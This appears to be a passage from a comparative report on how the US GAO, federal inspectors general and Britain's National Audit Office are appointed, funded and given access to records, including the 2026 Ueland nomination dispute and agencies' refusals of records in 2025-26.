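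The elections of November 2026 then gave Democrats control of the next Senate, which would sit from January. *Sinister Plot to Install ‘Project 2025’ Operative Is Busted* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Paul asked for names and that Democratic members of the commission complained he had given them less than 24 hours. Mark Lee Greenblatt was himself one of the IGs dismissed in January 2025. Paul had also scheduled a confirmation hearing for 19 November before there was a nominee.

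On 16 November the President nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to lead GAO. According to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*, Ueland had spent most of his earlier career as a Republican aide in the Senate and had been Trump's legislative director during the first term. His superior at OMB, Russell Vought, had called GAO "something that shouldn't exist".

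**Did the President have to use the commission?** Walker told Marketplace that the process was illegal. He, Dodaro and the economist Steve Hanke make a fuller case against it in *To appoint the next comptroller general of the United States* (Dodaro, 2026). They concede that the 1980 law does not expressly require the President to choose from the commission's list. The Senate report on the bill said that he could look elsewhere "in his discretion", but should give the list "great weight". They argue that he cannot give weight to a list that nobody has drawn up. A president who dislikes the names can ask the commission for more, and every earlier nominee since 1980 came from one of its lists.

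Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supported Ueland, told the hearing that the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law, but he was not sure it had followed the law's whole spirit, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

The President probably had the stronger argument on the narrow legal question, since a law that lets him reject every name on the commission's list can hardly stop him from nominating someone else. But Congress plainly intended him to have the list first. Congressional leaders share the blame for his bypassing the commission. They had almost eleven months to convene it, and Republicans held most of its seats, so it might have proposed candidates he liked. Delay alone would not have been unusual, since the commission took more than a year to start work after Bowsher retired in 1996.

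**Could an OMB official oversee OMB?** The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that GAO was examining about two dozen matters connected with the administration's spending. These included the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, which Ueland had overseen. GAO had also repeatedly found that OMB unlawfully withheld money, and only the Comptroller General can sue to release it. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, called Ueland's connection with Vought troubling for that reason. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, said OMB had refused to cooperate with several GAO audits while Ueland was helping to run it.

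Ueland told the committee that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He argued that his knowledge of OMB would be useful at GAO, and gave GAO a "medium" grade because so many items remained on its High Risk List. He distanced himself from Vought's view that GAO should not exist. He promised to resist interference and to take legal advice about when to withdraw from a case.

Ueland's answers on withheld money were less reassuring. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026) reports that he called himself "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify them. He also said he had deliberately not read GAO's findings against OMB, so as not to prejudge them. Ueland helped run the office those findings concerned, so his reticence is harder to justify than a judge's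 would be about a pending case. Nor can a Comptroller General wait for the courts to settle every dispute, since he is the one who has to bring the case.

On 30 November, 540 former GAO employees wrote to the committee to oppose Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the office. They feared that if one party came to see GAO's leader as partisan, its members could dismiss even the office's strongest evidence. Career staff might go on producing rigorous work that Congress no longer trusted. This argument did not depend on Ueland being dishonest. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes it at length. WFTV reported that more than 20 former inspectors general had already written against the nomination.

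An auditor who resists pressure is of little use to Congress if half its members do not believe the findings.

The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, with all Republicans in favour and all Democrats against. The full Senate had not voted by 2 December. That day Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, confirmed that he would keep blocking the nomination because of the process, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026), which relays a HuffPost report. He had already refused to let Republican leaders include Ueland in a group of nominees for a single, faster vote. Senator Lisa Murkowski, also a Republican, likewise objected to the process rather than to Ueland.

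Senator John Curtis, by contrast, had worried that the choice was too partisan, but Ueland's promises of independence won him over (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*, 2026). Chuck Schumer promised that a future Democratic majority would make a bipartisan selection, according to Heckman's *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (2026).

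If the Senate confirmed Ueland, the rules that protect a good Comptroller General would protect him too. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) cites Bobby Kogan, a budget specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, who thinks Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held the presidency and both houses. They would still need one of the listed reasons, and a removal along party lines would probably damage GAO's reputation further. The choice of appointee matters a great deal because the term lasts 15 years and a bad appointment is hard to correct.

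### The charge that GAO is partisan

In September 2026 GAO concluded that the President had broken the law by cancelling $810 million of spending without Congress's approval. Vought replied on X that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal judgments depended on whether Democrats held the White House. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, also reports the administration's broader position that an office in the legislative branch has no authority over the executive.

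Dodaro had answered an earlier attack by Vought in 2025 by saying that Vought did not value transparency and accountability, and that GAO's work had saved taxpayers more than $1.2 trillion while he led it. This defended GAO's usefulness more than it rebutted the charge of bias. GAO's record under Democratic presidents is better evidence against that charge. The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog*, an opinion piece opposed to the administration, cites critical GAO findings on President Obama's health insurance exchange and on infrastructure and pandemic spending under President Biden.

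A few examples cannot prove that GAO applies the same standard to both parties. Comparing the number of findings against each president would not settle the question either, because presidents differ in what they do. Still, even while defending Ueland's nomination, Paul acknowledged bipartisan agreement that GAO "does a good job and is objective". He complained that waste and fraud had grown worse anyway, and he blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations.

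Some conservatives make a more practical case for new leadership. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) pointed out that GAO's own estimate of its financial benefits had fallen to $68 for each dollar of its budget, against a ten-year average of $116. The foundation also faulted GAO for being slow to put deadlines on its recommendations, and urged Republicans to fill the post before they lost the chance. These are fair reasons to want a more energetic Comptroller General, but they don't justify skipping the commission, whose role the foundation itself described as a legal requirement.

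### Money as a means of pressure

A government or legislature that cannot dismiss an auditor can still shrink the office by cutting its budget. Most of GAO's budget comes from an annual appropriation by Congress, which was about $812 million for fiscal year 2025. In the summer of 2025, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting it to about $415 million. Senate appropriators did not agree, and the final law for fiscal year 2026 kept the appropriation roughly level.

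A cut of that size would have done more immediate damage to GAO's work than most new Comptrollers General could. Even a level budget gradually reduces what GAO can do when salaries rise. Its staff is already about two-fifths smaller than in 1980, when it had about 5,500 people, according to The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO*. An auditor outside the executive is still vulnerable to the legislature that funds it, particularly when the president's party holds the majority there.

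The NAO's chair and the Comptroller and Auditor General jointly submit a budget estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs set up for the purpose and separate from the Committee of Public Accounts. The Commission must consider any advice from that committee or the Treasury, but it decides for itself whether to change the estimate, then lays it before the Commons. The Treasury can therefore argue for a lower figure but cannot impose one. Most of the audit institutions in IDI's survey lack this protection from their finance ministries.

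For 2026-27 the National Audit Office (2026) asked for £112.9 million net, which was £0.7 million more than the year before but 1.5% less after inflation. It expected another £40.3 million of income, much of it from fees that audited bodies pay. Fees can make an auditor reluctant to offend a client, as they sometimes do in company audits. The risk is smaller here because a government department cannot switch to another auditor.

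The NAO also promised to raise its target for financial benefits from £10 to £15 for every pound it costs. Both national auditors now justify their budgets with such ratios, which they calculate themselves. This could lead them to favour audits with large, countable savings over audits of subjects such as civil liberties or safety, where a good report may save no money.

IGs get their money through the executive's budget process. An IG sends a request to the agency head, who passes it to the President. The President's budget must show both the IG's request and the President's proposal. If the IG thinks the proposal would seriously hamper the office, the budget must also include the IG's comments. Congress then decides the amount. As with dismissals, the law makes executive pressure on an IG visible to Congress but relies on Congress to resist it.

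Visibility helps less when the executive withholds money that is already available. At the start of October 2025, OMB declined to release funds for CIGIE, the IGs' council, and its spokesman accused IGs of having become corrupt and partisan. CIGIE's website Oversight.gov, where the public could find reports from across government, went offline, along with several IG websites hosted there. OMB released some of the money in November, after Collins and her fellow Republican senator Charles Grassley objected. OMB could not have withheld GAO's money in this way, because legislative branch agencies control the release of their own appropriations.

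## How each overseer obtains information

A secure job and a protected budget are of little use to an auditor who cannot see the records. GAO, inspectors general and the NAO all have a legal right to see them, but the rights differ in what they cover and what the auditor can do about a refusal. For example, the officials who run a government payments database might refuse to give an auditor the log showing who opened the database.

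| | GAO | Inspector general | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the office can demand | Agency records it needs for its duties | All agency records about the agency's programmes and operations | Documents it reasonably requires from the body under examination |
| Time limit | 20 days to answer a formal request | No fixed number of days | No fixed number of days |
| Who hears of a refusal | The President, OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress | The agency head, then Congress | In practice, the Committee of Public Accounts |
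| Lawsuit against the agency | Yes, after a further 20 days | No | No special procedure |
| Records held outside government | Subpoena, where a law or agreement already gives access | Subpoena | Some contractors and grant recipients, mainly for audits of accounts |

### GAO's route from request to lawsuit

GAO's auditors first ask the agency for a record informally. If the agency does not produce it within a "reasonable time", which the law does not define, the Comptroller General can begin the formal procedure set out in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*.

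1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, citing his authority to inspect the log and his reason for wanting it.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe what the agency is withholding and why.
3. If GAO still has not been able to inspect the log, he may formally report the refusal to Congress, the President, the Attorney General, the OMB director and the agency head.
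4. After another 20 days he may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish disobedience to its orders as contempt.

The quickest route to court therefore takes 40 days from the formal request, on top of the time spent asking politely.

The Comptroller General cannot sue over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to him. The President or the OMB director can also block a lawsuit by certifying, within 20 days of the report, that the record is of a kind that agencies may keep from the public, such as internal deliberations or law enforcement files, and that disclosure could be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". The certificate must explain the reasons in full, and neither official may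 delegate the decision.

The OMB director could sign a certificate to protect OMB's own records, but he would have to give a written explanation under his own name, which is harder to defend than not replying to GAO.

Confidentiality alone is a weak reason for an agency to refuse GAO a record. GAO has to keep the record as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same statutory penalties as agency staff for leaking it.

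GAO's procedure for suing agencies covers only records, not refused interviews, though agencies must also give it information about their activities. When GAO studied whether Senator Tommy Tuberville's 11-month block on senior military promotions had harmed readiness, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders it approached would talk to it, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). GAO had to rely partly on their public statements.

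GAO can subpoena records from people outside the government, but only records to which a law or an agreement already gives it access. It has less power over someone who has left the government. GAO sent two letters to Tesla asking about Elon Musk's position in DOGE, one to Musk at the company's headquarters and one to an adviser in its Washington office. According to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, someone signed for both letters, but nobody answered them.

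### Walker v. Cheney

In 2001 a task force under Vice President Dick Cheney drew up a national energy policy. Henry Waxman and John Dingell, two senior House Democrats, asked GAO to find out whom the task force had met and what it had cost. Cheney's office objected that GAO had no authority to inquire and that disclosure would discourage people from giving the White House candid advice. GAO dropped its request for minutes and notes but still wanted names, dates and costs. David Walker, the Comptroller General, sent a formal demand in July 2001, filed his report in August and sued in February 2002, the first time GAO had sued a federal official for access to records. The White House did not use the certificate that would have blocked the suit.

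Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. Bates reasoned that Walker had not been injured personally and that any loss was Congress's. But no committee had subpoenaed the records, and neither house had authorised the lawsuit. Walker did not appeal.

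The case took almost 17 months from the demand letter to the ruling. GAO still had a right to records afterwards, but agencies had reason to doubt that a court would enforce it.

Congress tried to fix the standing problem with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017. The U.S. Code now authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the records he needs, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and courts must recognise that authorisation until Congress repeals it. This answers Bates's point that Congress had not backed the lawsuit, but it may not be enough, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive by statute. GAO does not appear to have tested the new wording in court, which is understandable because agencies would probably stop taking the threat of a lawsuit seriously after a second defeat.

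### Agencies that refused GAO in 2025 and 2026

GAO could manage without lawsuits as long as most agencies felt obliged to cooperate. In April 2025 Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, told senators that OMB "has not been responsive" to questions about frozen funds. He made the same complaint about the Environmental Protection Agency. The Hill's *White House budget office ‘has not been responsive’ to probes into frozen*, however, quotes the agency as saying first that this was news to it, and later that Dodaro was referring to delays under President Biden.

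OMB defended its position openly the next month in a letter from its general counsel, Mark Paoletta, according to Government Executive's *White House says it will cooperate with top watchdog only when it* (2025). Paoletta called GAO's requests "voluminous, burdensome and inappropriately invasive" and counted around 50 open GAO reviews involving OMB. He wrote that OMB would keep cooperating, but not in ways that would "unduly impede" its work on the President's agenda. GAO replied that only a small fraction of its work involved OMB.

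The access law has no general exception for requests that an agency finds burdensome. Congress did provide a signed certificate for refusing a record whose disclosure would damage the government's work. Fifty reviews are a real burden for an office of a few hundred people, and an auditor who asks for everything can slow down the work it is auditing.

OMB tells each agency how much of its money it may spend and when, in documents called apportionments. GAO uses them to check whether the President is unlawfully withholding funds. In March 2025 OMB took down the public website where the law required it to post them, then declined to give them to GAO directly, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026). Many other agencies also failed to supply the schedules or answer GAO's questions.

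GAO got the data back after Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a nonprofit, sued under the law on public posting. In July, a district judge ordered OMB to restore the site, and an appeals court let the order take effect in August. The general public's right to the data worked better in this case than GAO's special right of access.

**DOGE staff.** GAO asked the Executive Office of the President and 25 agencies about the jobs, training and financial disclosures of DOGE staff who had held posts in the Executive Office. Fifteen agencies replied, including six that said they had no such staff. The other ten had not supplied the information by late July 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions but gave GAO no documents and did not respond to its requests for interviews. GAO identified 206 people from court filings and other sources but could not determine how many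 had taken ethics training or disclosed their finances (*DOGE*, 2026).

At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders named OMB, the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education, and the Small Business Administration as especially uncooperative. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told employees that some agencies had denied GAO's authority because a request came from a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a committee, at that time a Democrat. NOTUS obtained accounts of the meeting, which GAO confirmed.

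The agencies' objection has some basis in law. The U.S. Code provision on programme evaluations requires GAO to act when either house orders an evaluation or a committee requests one, and it does not mention ranking members. But it also lets the Comptroller General evaluate a programme on his own initiative. Under the access provision, his right to records depends on what he needs for his duties, regardless of who suggested the audit. The objection therefore looks like a poor reason to withhold a record, though it may still delay access by several months.

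The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where Paoletta had moved from OMB, refused to cooperate with GAO for much of 2025, so GAO's analysts had to rely on public court filings, official notices and press releases. Paoletta then criticised their work as "incomplete".

These cases do not establish how common refusals are, because they involve unusually sensitive subjects and GAO does not count the audits that run into access problems. GAO told NOTUS in August 2026 that "the vast majority of agencies" still cooperated, and Emmanuelli Perez said that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work. The problem also predates 2025. In its 2024 annual report, GAO complained that the Education Department under Biden regularly delayed providing information about its student aid form until members of Congress intervened.

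GAO's leaders have advised staff to consider narrowing their requests for records, to track missed deadlines and to ask supervisors or members of Congress for help. This approach probably gets more records than a lawsuit would, but it can also let an agency that resists end up with a smaller audit than GAO first planned.

### How an inspector general gets the same record

Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* (2025) notes that inspectors general can take documents and data directly from their agencies' cloud systems. An auditor in an IG's office with the right login, for example, could read a database log without having to request it.

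If an inspector general's (IG's) office has no login for an agency system, the IG asks the officials who run it for the information. The Inspector General Act entitles the IG to timely access to all the agency's records on its programmes and operations, and the agency must comply. If the IG thinks someone has unreasonably refused, the IG must report this to the agency head without delay. For a particularly serious problem, the IG can send the agency head a report that the head must pass to Congress within seven days. The IG's regular reports to Congress must also describe any attempt to restrict or significantly delay access.

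The IG cannot take the agency to court over the log. IGs can subpoena documents from contractors, grant recipients, banks and other outside parties, and a federal court can enforce those subpoenas, but the Act requires IGs to obtain federal agencies' documents by other means. This subpoena power is broader than GAO's because the IG does not need an existing right of access to the outside party's records. But most IGs cannot compel testimony, so an official who resigns can usually decline an interview.

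The IG's route is much faster than GAO's for an ordinary refusal, because a Secretary who supports the IG can tell the database's managers to produce the log that afternoon. It works badly when the Secretary wants to keep the log hidden, because the IG's first appeal is to the Secretary.

### The Justice Department dispute

Until 2010 the Justice Department's IG routinely received grand jury material, wiretap records and consumer credit information when he needed them for a review. That year lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, decided that the laws protecting these records applied to the IG too. He then needed permission from the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General, who gave it for particular reviews. The work went ahead, but often late, and the IG depended on the goodwill of officials he was supposed to oversee.

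Other agencies made similar arguments. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress about access problems at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board, a small agency that investigates industrial accidents.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies normally treat as binding, largely sided with the FBI in July 2015. It concluded that the IG's general right to "all records" did not clearly override specific laws on wiretaps, grand juries and credit reports. The department could share such records for many of the IG's reviews, but not all.

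This legal argument was reasonable, because courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one. But it was a strange reading of a law meant to let someone examine the department without its consent. Michael Horowitz, then the department's IG, objected that "all records" should include every record.

Congress agreed with Horowitz. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 settled a dispute of about six years over whether the Justice Department's IG could see records that he used to receive routinely. Under the Act, an IG's right of access applies despite any other law, unless a statute expressly refers to the IG and limits that right. The Act also exempted IGs from a law restricting computerised comparisons between agencies' records, as the Congressional Research Service explains. An IG can now compare a list of benefit recipients with a payroll, for example, without following that law's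 procedures.

Congress left in place an older power that lets some agency heads halt an IG's audit, investigation or subpoena to protect matters such as intelligence, undercover operations or open criminal investigations. The heads of the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury have this power, as do the heads of a few other bodies. A head who uses it must give the IG written reasons, which then go to Congress. In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used the power to delay the publication of an IG report on alleged links between the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and crack cocaine dealers. The report came out about six months later.

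Some department heads can order their IG to abandon an audit, which is useful when the audit could expose an informant. No department head can do this to GAO, so GAO is better protected in this respect, although it may still lose access to a sensitive record.

### The Education Department in 2025

In 2025, the Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, reported to Congress that "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" were preventing her office from doing its job when it asked administration officials for documents, staff and information. President Trump replaced her less than two weeks later, in June. According to Just Security, he wrote to Congress that he did so because new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities".

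The timing does not prove that Trump replaced Rocque because of her report. He had been removing IGs since January, mostly without any known dispute over records. But seeing a colleague replaced after she used the remedy the law gave her could make other acting IGs more careful, whatever his motive.

GAO also complained about the Education Department, under both Biden and Trump. The department could delay GAO's work, but neither the Secretary nor the President could replace the Comptroller General for complaining. An IG usually has better routine access than GAO, but GAO risks less by openly disputing access with an agency.

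Congress can make up for some of the IG's weakness. When the Commerce Department threatened to withhold records from its IG, Congress used its control over the budget of the department's general counsel to make the department hand them over. This works only if enough members side with the IG.

### The NAO's right and its limits

The National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) access at "all reasonable times" to the documents he reasonably requires for a value-for-money examination. He can also require whoever holds a document to give him the information and explanations he needs. These powers are wider than the right GAO can enforce in court, because they cover explanations as well as records.

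The right is also narrower in that it covers only documents in the custody or control of the body the C&AG is examining. If the payments database belonged to the Treasury but a contractor kept the log, the NAO might have to ask the Treasury to get the log. For audits of accounts, the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 extended the C&AG's access to records held by some contractors and grant recipients.

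The 1983 Act has no equivalent of GAO's 20-day letter and sets no penalty for a refusal. The C&AG could presumably ask a court to enforce his right, but in practice he has easier options. He can tell the Committee of Public Accounts, which can question the department's most senior civil servant in public. He also certifies the department's accounts, and if officials withhold evidence he needs for the audit, he can qualify his opinion, stating publicly that he could not fully confirm the figures. GAO has this option with only a few agencies, because IGs or private firms audit most departments' accounts.

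The case of the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) shows how much a legal right of access matters. In the 2000s the C&AG had no statutory access to the BBC and examined it by agreement with its governing trust. For a report on the cost of radio programmes, published in February 2009, the NAO wanted to know what presenters earned. The BBC considered itself bound to keep their pay confidential and would release the figures only if the C&AG, Tim Burr, signed an agreement restricting how he could use them. Burr declined because the agreement would have given the BBC a say in what he told Parliament, and he published the report without the figures.

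Cheney's office and the BBC both argued that they had to protect other people's confidences, and the auditors in both disputes had to publish less than they wanted. The British dispute was easier to resolve because nobody had to settle a constitutional question. A new royal charter in 2017 made the C&AG the BBC's auditor.

### What an overseer learns by being there

An auditor has to know that a record exists before demanding it. GAO's formal letter must identify the records GAO wants and why, and an agency can answer a poorly targeted request truthfully without providing anything useful. Someone who has worked at the agency for years is more likely to know, for example, that the payments database has two logs and which one to read.

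GAO can be left without information it has requested even when an agency is willing to hand over documents. The Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO many of the documents it requested about DOGE's access to sensitive data, but would not provide certain screenshots or hold a routine walk-through meeting, where the auditors could have verified the information in the documents. An IG's auditor with a login could have taken the screenshots herself. The Daily Herald's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation into how DOGE accessed*, a *Washington Post* report from May 2026, explains that the department was worried about differences between what it gave GAO and what it produced in lawsuits. GAO's lawyer proposed several ways to address this, but the department's lawyer replied about two hours later that its position had not changed and that it would like to close the matter.

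Conversation is harder to replace, because a statute could not easily create a right to what people mention informally. An IG's staff meet the agency's employees in corridors and at routine meetings, and they hear which project is in trouble before anyone writes it down. Some of this information is never recorded. For example, the Treasury's payments bureau could not list what the second DOGE employee had seen over the shoulders of its staff. A demand for records would not have produced that list, though the staff might have remembered some of what the employee saw.

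Employees also bring complaints to IGs. The Inspector General Act authorises IGs to receive these complaints, prohibits reprisals against employees who make them, and generally forbids IGs to reveal an employee's identity without consent. GAO also takes complaints through a hotline, FraudNet, but an employee worried about one office may not think to call an auditor for the whole government.

Staff may not confide in an IG even when the IG works close by, and some may prefer an outsider whom their managers cannot influence. In April 2025 an IT employee at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, alleged to Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March and unlawfully entered the board's case management systems. GAO checked the sign-in logs for DOGE accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The finding was sound for those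 dates, but they fell after the alleged intrusion, so it did not test the employee's allegation. GAO explained that it did not want to overlap with the board's own IG, who was already investigating.

### Resident audit teams

An outside office can get some of these advantages by stationing its own auditors at the body it audits. They have desks, building passes and, ideally, read-only access to the main systems. They stay long enough to learn who keeps which records, so their formal requests can name the exact log and dates they need. The outside office still sets their tasks, pays them and decides their promotions.

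GAO used this method widely in the twentieth century, when many of its Washington auditors worked inside the departments. It also opened an office in Saigon during the Vietnam War and later stationed a few auditors in Baghdad, because it could hardly follow wartime spending from Washington. The NAO gets a weaker version of the same benefit from its audits of accounts. Its teams return to each department every year, and what they learn about its systems can help colleagues who later examine the department's value for money.

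Resident teams are expensive. GAO has about 3,000 people to cover the whole federal government, so it can afford to station staff permanently at an agency only where the money or the risk is very large. An uncooperative agency can also stop inviting resident auditors to meetings, and GAO's power to sue for records would not restore that access.

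## Choosing what to examine, publishing it and getting a response

An auditor with access to every record still has to decide what to examine and get someone to act on the findings. Congress chooses most of GAO's subjects, while Britain's C&AG chooses his own. An inspector general chooses some subjects freely, examines others because a statute requires it, and takes up others in response to complaints.

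### Who sets the work programme

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1921 Act required the Comptroller General to investigate when either house, or a committee responsible for revenue or spending, ordered it. Laws and congressional requests now account for more than nine-tenths of GAO's audit work in a typical year. GAO gives priority to audits that a law or a committee report requires, then to requests from congressional leaders and from the chairs and ranking members of committees, whom it treats alike. It seldom has staff to spare for requests from other members. The Comptroller General keeps a small share of the office's time for subjects he chooses.

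Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that "our priorities are the Congress' priorities." FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that she also warned that GAO might take longer to start audits because it had lost so many staff. GAO can't easily refuse an audit that a law requires, so audits that nobody has ordered will probably be delayed the most.

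This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the third Mexico principle, under which a legislature should not direct an auditor's choice of subjects. But it means that someone in Congress wants the answer to nearly every question GAO asks. Because requests from ranking members count as much as those from chairs, the majority party cannot keep GAO from examining a subject that embarrasses its own president, though neither party has a reason to request work on a subject that embarrasses both.

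British law gives the C&AG complete discretion over which value-for-money examinations to carry out and how. He must consider proposals from the Committee of Public Accounts but need not follow them. MPs and the public can also suggest subjects, and the National Audit Office answers about 1,000 letters and messages a year. In 2025-26 it examined waiting times for driving tests, the F-35 fighter aircraft and the country's resilience to severe space weather.

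In return for this freedom, the C&AG may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives. A December 2025 NAO analysis of the asylum system concluded that ministers' reforms had often been short-term reactions to large backlogs and rising costs. The auditors could criticise how the government handled asylum claims, but not its decision about how many refugees the country should accept. This line is less clear in practice than in the statute, because readers will draw their own conclusions about a policy objective if auditors show that no department could meet it at a reasonable cost.

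IGs can start reviews themselves or at the request of Congress or the President. They also have statutory duties each year, such as the Homeland Security IG's annual evaluation of the department's information security. According to the Congressional Research Service, IGs in the executive branch must also identify their agencies' most serious management problems each year, and the agency head must print the list unaltered in the agency's annual report. In a small office, this compulsory work can take up most of the auditors' time. Employee complaints fill much of the rest, and they are more likely to expose a dishonest manager than a badly designed programme that everyone is running as instructed.

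### Who can investigate a crime

Neither the NAO nor GAO can arrest or prosecute anyone. Some NAO reports have "investigation" in the title, including the one on driving tests, but these only establish the facts where people are worried about public spending. GAO has long had a small team that looks into alleged federal crimes such as contract fraud.

IGs have much stronger investigative powers. They can issue subpoenas and put people under oath, and many employ criminal investigators who carry firearms, execute search warrants and make arrests. An IG with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must promptly report it to the Attorney General, whose prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

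Officials are likely to take questions more seriously from an office that can refer their answers to a prosecutor, but they may also be less candid when its auditors ask how a programme could work better. The power to refer cases is also limited because federal prosecutors belong to the executive branch. An IG who finds evidence against one of the President's allies has to hand it to a department that the President controls. GAO's auditors can at least publish their findings without a prosecutor's agreement.

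### From draft to publication

All three kinds of auditor show a draft to the people they have criticised. This catches mistakes and is fair to officials who may otherwise learn about a damaging finding from a newspaper. The auditors differ mainly in how much of the argument the public sees and who reads the finished report first.

| | GAO | Inspector general | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comments on the draft | The agency | The agency | The department's accounting officer |
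| Time for comments | Usually 7 to 30 days | The IG decides, often 30 days | No limit in law |
| What readers see of a disagreement | The agency's letter and GAO's answer | The agency's response | Usually nothing |
| Who receives the final report first | The members of Congress who requested it | The agency head | The House of Commons |
| When the public can read it | At once, or up to 30 days later if the requester asks | Within three days | At once |

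GAO may give an agency more than 30 days to comment only if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the extension would likely make the report more accurate. An agency cannot stop publication by failing to comment. GAO usually prints the agency's letter at the back of the report and replies to it in the text, so readers can see, for example, which recommendations the Treasury's payments bureau accepted.

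A member of Congress who requested a GAO report can have the office delay its release for up to 30 days. The member cannot change the text but can use the time to prepare a hearing or a press conference. The privilege is modest, but it gives one side of a political argument access to the report up to a month before the other.

An IG must post each audit, inspection or evaluation on the office's website within three days of giving it to the agency head, who therefore has very little time to delay an unwelcome report. The agency head receives the IG's half-yearly summary by the end of April or October, and has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 to release it to the public. The agency head may add comments but cannot change the text.

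The three-day rule does not generally cover reports of investigations into individuals, unless they recommend corrective action. IGs must also leave out information that other laws protect, such as classified material and grand jury evidence. The rule does not expressly bind the seven IGs who work under separate statutes. The Capitol Police IG's website, for instance, lists only other auditors' reviews of the IG's own work.

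In Britain, the C&AG's reports normally appear as House of Commons papers, which protects the office from defamation suits. Members of Parliament can get copies shortly before publication, on condition that they keep them confidential, according to the National Audit Office.

### Whether agreeing the facts softens the NAO's reports

Before publishing each value-for-money report, NAO auditors try to agree the facts in it with the department, a process they call clearance. They do this mainly because a committee hearing often follows, and the department's most senior official cannot use up the committee's time disputing figures he has already accepted.

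The risk is that officials will bargain over what the report says. An auditor with a deadline may agree to replace "failed" with "faced challenges", or drop a paragraph that the department has contested for three weeks. GAO's auditors face similar pressure, but their readers can compare the finding with the agency's objections, while the NAO's readers usually see only the final version.

The NAO responds that departments agree only whether the facts are accurate and fairly presented. The C&AG decides the conclusions and recommendations, and can publish without the department's consent. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because a conclusion depends on which facts remain in the report to support it.

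The published reports can be critical of departments. In 2024 the NAO reported that the Home Office had sidestepped some of its normal procedures to buy a site at Northeye for asylum seekers. It had asked for an exemption from the usual check on property purchases, and the check, when finally carried out, identified a risk of contamination. The contamination eventually made the site unsuitable.

A survey of senior officials in audited bodies provides weaker evidence. In 2025-26, 91% of them said the NAO's audits of accounts were of good quality, but only 72% said so of its value-for-money work, below the office's target of 80%. Officials would presumably have rated this work higher if the auditors had flattered them, but they may simply have found some of the reports poor. External reviewers judged that 95% of the 2025 value-for-money reports met the required standard, which is reassuring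 about the evidence in the reports but shows little about what the auditors took out.

The NAO also works closely with the government in ways other than clearance. In March 2026 the C&AG signed a joint letter with the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, encouraging ministers and civil servants to innovate more when they buy goods and services. The purpose was sensible, because fear of a critical audit can make officials too cautious. But an official whose risky contract goes wrong can now defend it by citing a letter the auditor signed.

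Clearance probably affects the tone of reports more than their substance. Confirming this would require comparing drafts with the published versions, but the drafts are confidential. The NAO could remove much of the doubt by printing the department's comments, as GAO does, while still agreeing as many facts as possible with it beforehand.

### What happens after publication

A critical NAO report often leads to a hearing. NAO auditors supported 57 sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts in 2025-26, up from 37 the year before. The committee questions the officials responsible and usually publishes its own report with recommendations. The government must reply publicly, normally within two months, in a document called a Treasury minute, which gives its position on each recommendation and a date for carrying out those it accepts. By this stage the department is answering to MPs from several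 parties, who are harder to ignore than a letter from an auditor.

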